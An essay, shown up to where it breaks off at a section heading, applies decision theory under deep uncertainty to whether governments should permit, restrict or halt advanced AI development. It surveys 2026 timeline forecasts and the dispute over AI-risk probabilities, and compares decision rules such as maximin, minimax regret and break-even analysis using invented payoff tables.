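# Robust decision-making under deep uncertainty for governing advanced AI

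## What deep uncertainty about advanced AI means

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a branch of policy analysis for problems on which experts cannot agree about the odds, or even about how the system works. Its methods took shape in long-range planning for water supply, energy and climate change, where today's choices bind people for decades. Governments now face the same kind of problem with artificial intelligence (AI), but have much less time to deal with it. The largest hopes and fears concern transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about change comparable to or greater than that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

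A government has to decide now how far developers may go towards advanced AI. It can permit the work under existing law; attach conditions, such as requiring developers to test their systems for dangerous abilities and guard them against theft; limit who may build or release the most capable systems; or halt the work for some years. Delaying the decision permits the work in the meantime. Any of these courses could end badly. A halt may prevent new medicines from saving lives and may hand the lead to a rival state, while permission may let through a system that nobody can control. The choice would be painful even with agreed odds for each outcome, but ministers lack those odds and so cannot rely on the familiar method of weighing outcomes by their probability.

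### Risk, uncertainty, ignorance and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Under *risk*, the probabilities of outcomes are known. Suppose a company's AI system has decided a million refund requests, and auditors have found that 2,000 of the decisions were wrong. As long as new requests resemble the old ones, the company can expect about two errors per thousand and set money aside for them.

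Under *Knightian uncertainty*, one can list the possible outcomes but has no basis for assigning them probabilities. For example, a rival state or a criminal group might steal the world's most capable AI system next year, or the developer's defences might hold, but too few comparable cases exist to give a rate for any of these outcomes. Under *ignorance*, which is worse, nobody can list the outcomes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Anyone who tries today to list the institutions of a society in which AI systems do most of the science is in much the same position.

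*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines *deep uncertainty* as the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the models that describe how the system works, the probabilities of the main unknowns in those models, or the value to place on the outcomes. Because disagreement counts as well as ignorance, a government can face deep uncertainty even when every expert feels sure, if they are sure of different things. A proposal to halt the training of larger AI systems involves all three kinds of uncertainty. Ministers' advisers disagree about whether AI that does AI research would speed up its own improvement, how likely people are to lose control of it, and how much freedom and prosperity a society should give up for protection.

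### Forecasts of 2026

We can judge how far informed people's forecasts differ only if we know the exact questions they answered. The broadest survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in which a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) answered questions between 20 April and 11 May. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

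The institute then asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and for the year this will happen if it does. The median expert gave 80% and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047. Those years assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives the experts roughly a 40% chance by 2050, lower than the 50% a reader might infer from the date alone. Respondents were also predicting a panel's opinion. Critics found an error in how the institute had presented answers to an earlier question of this form, and the institute revised its report, as the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records.

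In the same survey, experts estimated how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, using a ten-level scale. They gave a 35% chance to the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to the top level, reserved for events like the rise of humans. The last two add up to about a one-in-three chance of a clearly transformative change within 14 years.

Others expect it much sooner. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have placed superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason was progress in mathematics, where AI went from barely coping with high-school competition problems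 in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions, in 2026. Patel thinks the same mix of persistence and wide knowledge will be even more useful in AI research, because developers need a training recipe to work but don't need a theory of why it does.

Two weeks later Patel hosted Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to Patel's summary, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. In the conversation, Erdil gave 10 to 20% to a related event, a "software-only singularity" within three years, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much on a fixed stock of computing hardware that perhaps ten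 years of progress take six months. The summary gives his median date for "full automation" as 2040 but does not define the phrase. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was more alarmed than Erdil about the short run. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he saw a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year.

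These people are partly answering different questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates six events whose dates people call "timelines": an AI system gains some ability, AI has some effect in the physical world, human decisions can no longer change the course of events, AI takes over AI research, AI is visibly in charge, and everyone is dead. Different definitions explain only part of the gap, because Patel sets a higher bar (the best expert in every field) than the panel (the 90th percentile) and still expects AI to clear it some twenty years earlier. Timing explains some of the rest, since the panel answered before the results of the summer and autumn that changed Patel's view.

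### Disagreement about facts, models and values

Some disputes concern facts, and measurement can settle them. In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam argued that AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating, as Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion* recounts. In November METR, an independent evaluation organisation, concluded after three months inside the developer Anthropic that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before. METR relied on data that are not public, so outsiders have to guess how far they can rely on the finding, but access to records can answer this sort of question.

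People who agree that AI progress has accelerated can still disagree about models of what causes what. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, and Patel expects such gains to compound. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has accelerated, but they find that each further unit of progress requires more research spending, and they estimate that new ideas in AI are getting harder to find. If they are right, the feedback from AI speeding up AI research will weaken before it becomes an explosion. Data on past progress cannot settle this disagreement because nobody has yet observed a fully automated research process.

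A second such dispute is about how well older technologies predict the course of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, since people and organisations adapt slowly. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to get visible productivity gains from electric dynamos, because owners had to redesign the factories. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project instead expects a feedback loop of AI improving AI to begin within two to ten years, mostly inside AI companies, which have every reason to use their own products at once. The two sides could agree about everything AI has done so far and still hold these different views.

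People would still disagree about values even if their forecasts converged. Some count extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it rules out every future life, while others give most weight to people now alive. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they see no clear way to measure how bad it would be to break that principle.

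### The argument that AI risk probabilities lack grounding

A common way to handle uncertainty is to estimate the probability of each outcome and weigh costs against benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject this approach for the risk that AI destroys humanity. They argue from political legitimacy that a state imposing burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, owes an explanation to the people burdened. A probability alone is not an explanation, so the forecaster must show where it comes from, and Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to do that.

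One way to estimate a probability is by induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. For human extinction through AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find no usable class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that this differs from other forecasts only in degree, since choosing a reference class always takes judgement.

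Another way to estimate a probability is to deduce it from a model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and can use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For AI there is no such physical system to model. Some forecasters assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much less well founded than any in the asteroid case and has no bearing on loss of control.

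That leaves personal judgement, and estimates based on it vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts' upper quartile (12%) was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile (close to zero). Narayanan and Kapoor judged the participants' written reasons to be the kind of speculation anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind them.

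A small calculation shows how such a spread affects a decision. Suppose a government values permission at +10 if no catastrophe follows and −1,000 if one does, and values a halt at 0. The expected value of an option is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected value of permission is 10 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p*, which is higher than that of a halt only when *p* is below about 1%. The last column repeats the calculation for a government that values a catastrophe at −100 instead.

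| Estimate from the 2022 tournament | Probability | Value of permission, loss −1,000 | Value of permission, loss −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, upper quartile | 12% | −111.2 | −3.2 |
| AI experts, median | 3% | −20.3 | +6.7 |
| Superforecasters, upper quartile | 1% | −0.1 | +8.9 |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | +6.2 | +9.6 |
| AI experts, lower quartile | 0.25% | +7.5 | +9.7 |

With the larger loss, the median expert's figure leads to a halt and the median superforecaster's to permission. With the smaller loss, both lead to permission. The payoffs are invented, and the calculation also assumes that a halt removes the danger, which is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor think that keeping powerful AI in few hands could make a catastrophe more likely. A reader commenting on their essay argues that a single figure for AI risk has no clear baseline. Forecasters seem to imagine AI growing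 more capable without getting safer, the reader says, but companies try to make their systems controllable and reliable as a normal part of developing a product. A minister needs two probabilities, one if the government acts and one if it does not. Christiano's forecast comes closer to this than most because it applies only if nobody slows down.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's good track record cannot stand in for an explanation. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always reports the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every rarer danger. Suppose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what then happened, it takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of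 the better score. Under the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, it takes about a trillion. The two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly there, so luck outweighs the difference between them unless there are very many forecasts.

These figures are large in good part because the forecasters answer separate sets of questions. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and comparing them by logarithmic score would take roughly a hundred thousand forecasts. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. An institute could eventually collect a thousand forecasts of rare events, but it could not find a thousand rare events that resemble human extinction through AI, so the case against track records rests mainly on the lack of a reference class.

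### The forecasters' reply and their record

Forecasters answer that a government that declines to state probabilities still relies on them implicitly. On the payoffs above, a government that weighs costs and benefits and permits the work is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 1%. Only a decision rule that uses no probabilities would avoid this. Stating an estimate lets other people criticise it, compare it with their own and track how it changes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and reached 70% on 11 February 2022, while commentators were still publishing confident denials. The invasion began on 24 February.

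Words such as "remote" and "serious" convey much less information than numbers, though numbers also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered a 15% chance of doom a techno-optimist's view.

The AI Futures Project disputes the idea that AI risk is a special case, because forecasts of nuclear war also diverge. On Metaculus, the lower and upper quartiles for a nuclear war before 2050 were 16% and 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. The group accepts that AI is harder to forecast, but only in degree. It also cites the first weeks of COVID-19, when some commentators pointed to exponential growth in cases and others trusted the base rate, under which most alarms come to nothing. Governments that waited for firm grounds lost the time when preparation was easy. The group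 acknowledges that it chose an example in which the alarm proved justified.

The COVID example is an argument against treating an unquantified danger as no danger, which is not quite Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They object to restrictions justified by numerical risk estimates, and they favour measures that help whether the risk turns out to be large or negligible. Their argument is weaker when they assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As another reader of their essay pointed out, someone who finds the risk impossible to estimate is badly placed to say whether a policy would raise or lower it.

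The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. This matters for the table above because Narayanan and Kapoor advise anyone who uses such estimates at all to prefer the superforecasters' lower ones.

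Later forecasts came closer but still underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with results on several benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. On FrontierMath, which contains very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, the forecast was 20 points too low. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, but METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

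Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones like these but warn that a benchmark score may reveal little about effects on work or safety. None of the results tests anyone's skill at predicting catastrophe. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are less reliable than forecasts of benchmark scores, and they have moved in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks the dates published by individual forecasters. In 2023 and 2024 they moved their dates earlier, and almost all who revised them in 2025 moved them later. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. A government that had relaxed its preparations to match the 2025 forecasts would have done so just before the forecasters reversed themselves.

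## Decision rules when probabilities are missing or disputed

A minister who trusts none of these forecasts must still permit AI development, restrict it or halt it. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, offers several rules for choosing without agreed probabilities. These rules can lead to opposite policies on the same problem, so a government should know what a rule commits it to before adopting it.

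### Three options in three futures

The payoffs in the table below are invented for illustration. They measure how much a government values each outcome (its utility), on a scale where a halt always yields 0. The conditions under "Restrict" eliminate most of the gains and prevent most of the harm.

| Option | AI stays ordinary | AI is transformative and controllable | AI is transformative and dangerous |
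|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 10 | 100 | −80 |
| Restrict | 4 | 38 | −20 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for Halt assume that the halt holds and that no rival state carries on the work.

Permit is best if AI stays ordinary or controllable, and Halt is best if it turns dangerous. Charles Manski (2026) points out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that it is logically impossible to maximise welfare in such a case without knowing which future will come. At most one can look for a reasonable way to choose. According to Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, almost everyone accepts the preliminary step of discarding any *dominated* option, meaning one that another option equals or beats in every future and beats in at least one. That step removes nothing here, because Permit and Halt are each best in some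 future, and Restrict does better than Permit if AI is dangerous and better than Halt if it isn't.

If the government had probabilities, it could choose the option with the highest expected value. The expected value of option *a* is the sum of *p*(*s*) × *v*(*a*, *s*) over all futures, where *p*(*s*) is the probability of future *s* and *v*(*a*, *s*) is the option's payoff in that future. Suppose the ordinary and controllable futures are equally likely, and let *p* be the probability of the dangerous one. The expected value is then 55 × (1 − *p*) − 80 × *p* for Permit and 21 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p* for Restrict. Permit is best until *p* reaches about 36%, Restrict is best from there to about 51%, and Halt is best above that.

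The government therefore only needs to know whether the probability of danger is above or below each of two thresholds, not its exact value. But the thresholds depend on the relative odds of the two harmless futures. If AI is three times as likely to stay ordinary as to become transformative and controllable, the thresholds fall to 25% and 38%, because permission then has a smaller expected benefit. If those odds are reversed, they rise to 44% and 60%.

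### Equal weights

The oldest advice for someone who does not know the probabilities at all, dating to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1774, is to treat every future as equally likely. Each of *n* futures gets probability 1/*n*, and the government chooses the option with the highest average payoff. Permit averages 10, Restrict 7.3 and Halt 0, so equal weights favour Permit. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn (1980) defended this as the wise way to treat complete ignorance.

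The main objection to the principle of treating outcomes as equally likely is that people who have no information about the odds also have no reason to think the odds are equal. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, calls the principle "essentially arbitrary" in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024).

The weights also depend on how the adviser divides up the futures. Suppose an adviser splits the dangerous future into two, one in which people lose control of AI systems and one in which criminals use them as weapons, with the same payoffs in both. Each of the four futures now gets a quarter of the weight. Permit averages −12.5, Restrict 0.5 and Halt 0, so Restrict wins. If the adviser adds a war over AI as a third kind of danger, again with the same payoffs, Permit averages −26 and Restrict −3.6,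 so Halt wins. An adviser can therefore make any of the three policies win by changing the list of futures, without learning anything about AI.

### Maximin and Hurwicz's rule

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, avoids the problem because listing the same bad outcome twice does not change an option's worst payoff. Under this rule, the decision-maker chooses the option whose smallest value of *v*(*a*, *s*) over all futures is largest. The worst payoffs are −80 for Permit, −20 for Restrict and 0 for Halt, so maximin favours Halt.

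Maximin ignores both likelihood and the gains an option gives up, so it would still favour Halt if the minister learned that the dangerous future had one chance in a million, or if controllable AI were worth 10,000 points instead of 100. Sunstein imagines a new technology that, compared with a ban, would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin favours the ban, even if the country would hardly notice a loss of $10 million. He also imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, alongside other hazards that are extremely bad and up to 90% likely. If it spends whatever it takes to remove each possible catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the hazards that are nearly certain.

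Economists have also often objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this criticism when no probabilities can be assigned, because risk aversion is an attitude to known odds. He accepts a version of it when officials can set bounds on the probabilities. If they know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, a rule that treats it like a 50% chance is hard to defend. Maximin's defenders, including the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner, recommend it only under special conditions associated with the precautionary principle.

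In 1951, Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that combines each option's best and worst payoffs. The decision-maker picks a number α between 0 and 1, then chooses the option with the largest value of α × (best payoff) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff). When α is 0, this is the maximin rule. In the example, Permit scores 180α − 80, Restrict scores 58α − 20, and Halt scores 0. The rule therefore selects Halt when α is below about 0.34, Restrict when α is between about 0.34 and 0.49, and Permit when α is higher.

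No evidence about AI could determine α, because it expresses how hopeful the minister chooses to be. The rule also ignores every payoff between the best and the worst. If permission lost 75 points in the ordinary future instead of gaining 10, Permit's score would not change, because its best payoff would still be 100 and its worst −80.

Hurwicz showed that ignoring the middle cases follows from assumptions that look harmless, as the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains. Suppose a person has consistent preferences and counts an option as better if it does better in every future. Suppose also that it does not matter to them which future carries which payoff, and that merging two futures changes nothing if each option has the same payoff in both. Such a person can consider only each option's best and worst cases. The post favors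 Hurwicz's general approach but finds this result too restrictive. A reader's comment under the post suggests that someone who refuses to give probabilities has no principled way to decide how much the middle cases should count.

### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose later work provides the main argument for using probabilities, thought maximin too pessimistic. In a 1951 review of Wald's book, he suggested comparing each option with the best option available in each future. The regret of option *a* in future *s* is the largest payoff any option yields in *s*, minus *v*(*a*, *s*). The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

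| Option | Regret if ordinary | Regret if controllable | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Restrict | 6 | 62 | 20 | 62 |
| Halt | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Minimax regret favours Restrict. A government that halts and then finds that AI would have been controllable has lost 100 points, a loss that minimax regret counts and maximin ignores. Manski has long recommended minimax regret for public policy because it limits how far a choice can fall short of the best one in any future.

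*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies across models that differ about how the climate and the economy work. It averages over uncertain numbers within each model, but assigns no probabilities to the models themselves and instead compares policies by their largest regret. This method favours cutting emissions faster. AI policy could likewise use probabilities for narrow questions with a track record, but not for the dispute over whether AI will rapidly improve itself.

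The best-known objection is that removing an option nobody would choose can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose the minister's lawyers advise that a halt would be illegal, and officials delete it from the list. In the dangerous future the best available payoff is now −20, so Permit's regret there falls from 80 to 60. Restrict's largest regret is still 62. The minister, who preferred Restrict to Permit, must now prefer Permit, although neither policy has changed and Halt would not have been chosen anyway. A defender can reply that one should judge a choice only against what was possible. That explains the reversal, but it helps little in politics, where people argue about what is possible and a campaigner could change the result by getting an unpopular option onto the list.

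### Why every rule has a fault

Theorists compare rules by testing them against conditions that any sensible rule seems bound to meet. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) is an early example. In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) uses the same approach to defend giving each possible future equal weight. He accepts that the results change when one future is split into two, but argues that every plausible rival rule has the same weakness.

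His proof needs only three options.

| Option | Future 1 | Future 2a | Future 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

At first, the only options are A and B, and future 2 has not been split. A pays 2 in future 1 and 1 in future 2, and B pays the reverse. Nothing favours either future, so A and B are equally good. If splitting a future makes no difference, they remain equally good once future 2 becomes 2a and 2b. B and C are also equally good, because they pay the same amounts in a different order. If adding an option never changes how two others compare, then A and C are equally good. But C must be better than A, because it pays as much in futures 1 and 2b and more in 2a.

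Every rule must violate at least one of these conditions. Equal weighting violates the condition about splitting futures, and minimax regret violates the condition about added options. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule sometimes fail to prefer an option that is plainly better. For example, maximin ranks Halt level with a gentler halt that allows some medical uses of AI and has a payoff of 5 in the controllable future and 0 elsewhere. Comparing the next-worst payoffs can break such ties, but the repaired rule then depends on how the futures are divided.

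Gustafsson concludes only that this sensitivity is a problem for everyone, so equal weights remain as arbitrary as before. His result is most useful as a warning against rejecting a rule for a single fault. A government can ask which fault would do the least damage in the decision it faces. If interested parties are writing the list of futures, equal weights encourage them to manipulate it. Minimax regret is more vulnerable to manipulation when they are fighting over the list of options.

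All these rules also need a finished table. The philosopher Casey Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, observes that decision theorists have mostly improved how to choose from a table and given less guidance on how to draw one up. If the minister's advisers had left out the dangerous future, Permit would have been best in every remaining one, and every rule would have selected it. Dominitz and Manski think a good decision-maker avoids both listing too few futures out of unfounded confidence and listing too many by disregarding credible information. They concede that this leaves open what counts as credible. In practical methods for deep uncertainty, much of the work goes into building the table, and analysts often satisfice across many futures instead of searching for a best option.

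### The case for assigning probabilities anyway

Many economists hold that a rational person always has probabilities, at least implicitly. Their strongest support is Savage's 1954 theorem that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions behaves as if maximising expected value with a single set of probabilities.

Two of the conditions matter most. First, a person must be able to rank all the options consistently, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Second, if two options have the same payoff in some future, the size of that payoff must not affect which of them the person prefers. Savage called this second condition the *sure-thing principle*, and maximin violates it. Suppose one policy yields 5 if AI stays ordinary and 5 if it is controllable, another yields 0 and 20, and both yield −10 if it is dangerous. The worst payoff is −10 for both, so maximin ranks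 them equally. If both instead yielded +10 in the dangerous future, the worst payoffs would be 5 and 0, and maximin would favour the first policy, even though the dangerous future gives no reason to prefer either policy in either case.

Sure-loss arguments, which go back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, are meant to support the same conclusion. A person whose willingness to bet does not fit any set of probabilities can accept a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. Governments can incur the same kind of loss without betting. Suppose one ministry spends 6 points on a safeguard that is worth 10 if AI turns dangerous, while another saves 1 point by scrapping a different safeguard that is also worth 10 in that future. Together they have spent 5 points and gained no protection, so the country is worse off in every future. This happens because the ministries are acting on incompatible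 views of the danger, and agreeing on one probability would have prevented it.

In *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that anyone is ever unable to assign probabilities, if vague ones count. On this view, decision rules that don't use probabilities are meant for a situation that never occurs.

These arguments show that a person's probabilities should be consistent, but not which probabilities to have. A minister who always acts as if the risk were 0.001% can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and so can one who always acts as if it were 60%. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) gives the example of someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless and never changes their mind. This person violates none of the axioms but is still irrational, because rational beliefs must also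 fit the evidence.

They then consider a government deciding whether to go to war with a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Experts disagree, and the best decision depends on whether the probability is 90% or 20%. They argue that picking 90% for the sake of consistency would be less rational than admitting ignorance. They mention two alternatives, keeping to the status quo unless there is good reason to leave it or preparing for the worst case, but regard neither as perfectly rational. For AI, the two lead to opposite decisions, since the status quo is that companies keep building more capable systems.

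The economist Ken Binmore recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his own theory outside what he termed a small world, though Savage never made clear how complicated a world could be and still count as small. A world that may contain self-improving AI seems unlikely to qualify.

### Ellsberg's urns and sets of probabilities

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices in which sensible people violate Savage's conditions and stand by their decisions. In one example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People first choose between winning $100 if a ball drawn at random is red and winning $100 if it is black. They then choose between winning $100 if the ball is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow.

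People very often prefer to bet on red over black in the first choice, and on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" in the second. No probabilities can explain both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. The two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow, and that payment is the same within each pair, so the choices violate the sure-thing principle. People seem to prefer bets with known odds, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow.

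The same thing happens with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the urn whose ratio they know. Ellsberg's evidence was informal, because he simply asked colleagues and others what they would do, and it cannot show that their choices were right. But he found that many reasonable people, including Savage, kept to their choices after reconsidering them in light of the axioms.

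Ellsberg called what these people were avoiding *ambiguity*. It depends on how much information someone has, how reliable it is and how much its sources agree. He expected ambiguity to be high where evidence is scarce or conflicting, or where people's expectations differ widely, and gave the results of research and development as an example. Forecasts of transformative AI fit this description closely.

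Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this attitude into a formal rule in 1989. *Maxmin expected utility* replaces the single set of probabilities with a collection, *C*, of every set the decision-maker considers reasonable. The decision-maker finds each option's lowest expected value across the members of *C*, then chooses the option for which this value is highest. In Ellsberg's urn, the share of black balls can be anything from none to two-thirds. The lowest expected value is $33 for a bet on red and $0 for a bet on black, while it is $67 for "black or yellow" and $33 for "red or yellow". The rule therefore selects red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", which is the common pattern of choices.

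If the ordinary and controllable futures in the payoff table are equally likely and the minister's advisers put the probability of danger between 10% and 40%, the rule favours Restrict. Permit and Restrict both do worst at 40%, where Permit has an expected value of 1 and Restrict 4.6. The rule would favour Permit if the advisers' highest estimate were 30%, and Halt if it were 60%. It reduces to ordinary expected value when *C* has one member, and to maximin when *C* contains every possible set of probabilities.

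Only the highest estimate matters in this example. Advisers whose estimates range from 0% to 40% lead to the same policy as advisers whose estimates range from 39% to 40%, and adding one adviser with a higher estimate can change the policy. Someone has to judge whose estimates are reasonable, and that judgment can affect the decision as much as choosing a single probability would. Analysts also don't have to use a rule this cautious. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) treats the cautious rule as one of several ways to turn a range of expected values into a decision, and requires only that analysts state which one they use.

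A range of probabilities answers the sure-loss argument. Someone who puts the danger between 10% and 40% can refuse to pay more than $10 for a ticket worth $100 if the danger comes, and refuse to sell such a ticket for less than $40. Nobody can trap that person into a certain loss, but the same caution can make them miss a certain gain. Suppose they are offered that ticket for $20, and later a ticket for $70 that pays $100 if the danger does not come. Each costs more than its lowest expected value, so the person, judging them separately, declines both. Together the tickets cost $90 and always pay $100. A buyer who sees both offers at once will accept them, so a government that uses ranges should judge related policies together.

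### Break-even analysis

Officials who cannot estimate a quantity can instead use *break-even analysis* to work out how large it would have to be to change their decision. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) illustrates this with an American rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost between $546 million and $620 million, and possibly as much as $924 million. It valued the benefits it could price at between $265 million and $396 million, or $595 million at the high end. On most reasonable assumptions, the costs exceeded those benefits by at least $200 million.

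The department went ahead because of benefits it had not put a dollar value on. Many of the victims are small children, sometimes hit by their own parents. Disabled and elderly people also find it harder to get out of the way, and cameras make parking easier. Break-even analysis replaces a vague appeal to these benefits with a specific claim that they are worth at least $200 million. That is equivalent to preventing about 22 deaths, at the $9 million per death that regulators then used.

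Sunstein suggests three ways to make the exercise more rigorous. Officials can look for an upper or lower bound on the missing quantity. They can compare it with something that already has an accepted value, as with the deaths above. If they can do neither, they can say which information is missing and under what conditions the policy would be justified.

Bounds on costs and benefits can settle a decision without any probabilities. In one example from Sunstein's later essay, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth having even at the bottom of the range. In another, a new technology costs society $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, so a ban would be a mistake. The method fails when the range crosses the break-even point and nobody can say on which side the true value lies. He illustrates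 this with a technology that has benefits of $900 million and a wide range of exceptionally serious harms, and another whose costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or far more, with human extinction among the possible costs.

The thresholds of 36% and 51% in the invented table are break-even probabilities. If every adviser puts the danger below 30%, they can all support Permit on these payoffs, whatever else they disagree about. If their estimates run from 20% to 60%, they fall on both sides of both thresholds, and the government must still choose a decision rule.

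The payoffs for advanced AI are also disputed, and larger losses lower the thresholds. If the two losses in the dangerous future were 100 times as large, the thresholds would fall to about 0.6% and 1%.

Published models disagree just as sharply. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much risk a planner who cares about everyone's welfare should accept. It assumes that transformative AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, and that people are moderately averse to risk and discount the future by 3% a year. In one case, an AI takeover brings a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction, and the AI may also prove impossible to correct, which could lead to extinction 50 years later. The planner should develop such AI only if the chance that it cannot be corrected is below 1.2%. If nobody can stop development, the model implies that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of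 its consumption each year to avoid the danger, even if the risk is only about 1%, the low estimate it associates with the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches nearly the opposite result by counting only the interests of people who already exist. They will all die eventually without some great medical advance, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The two calculations could use the same forecast of the danger and still recommend different policies, partly because they count different people's lives.

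## Robustness and the method of Robust Decision Making

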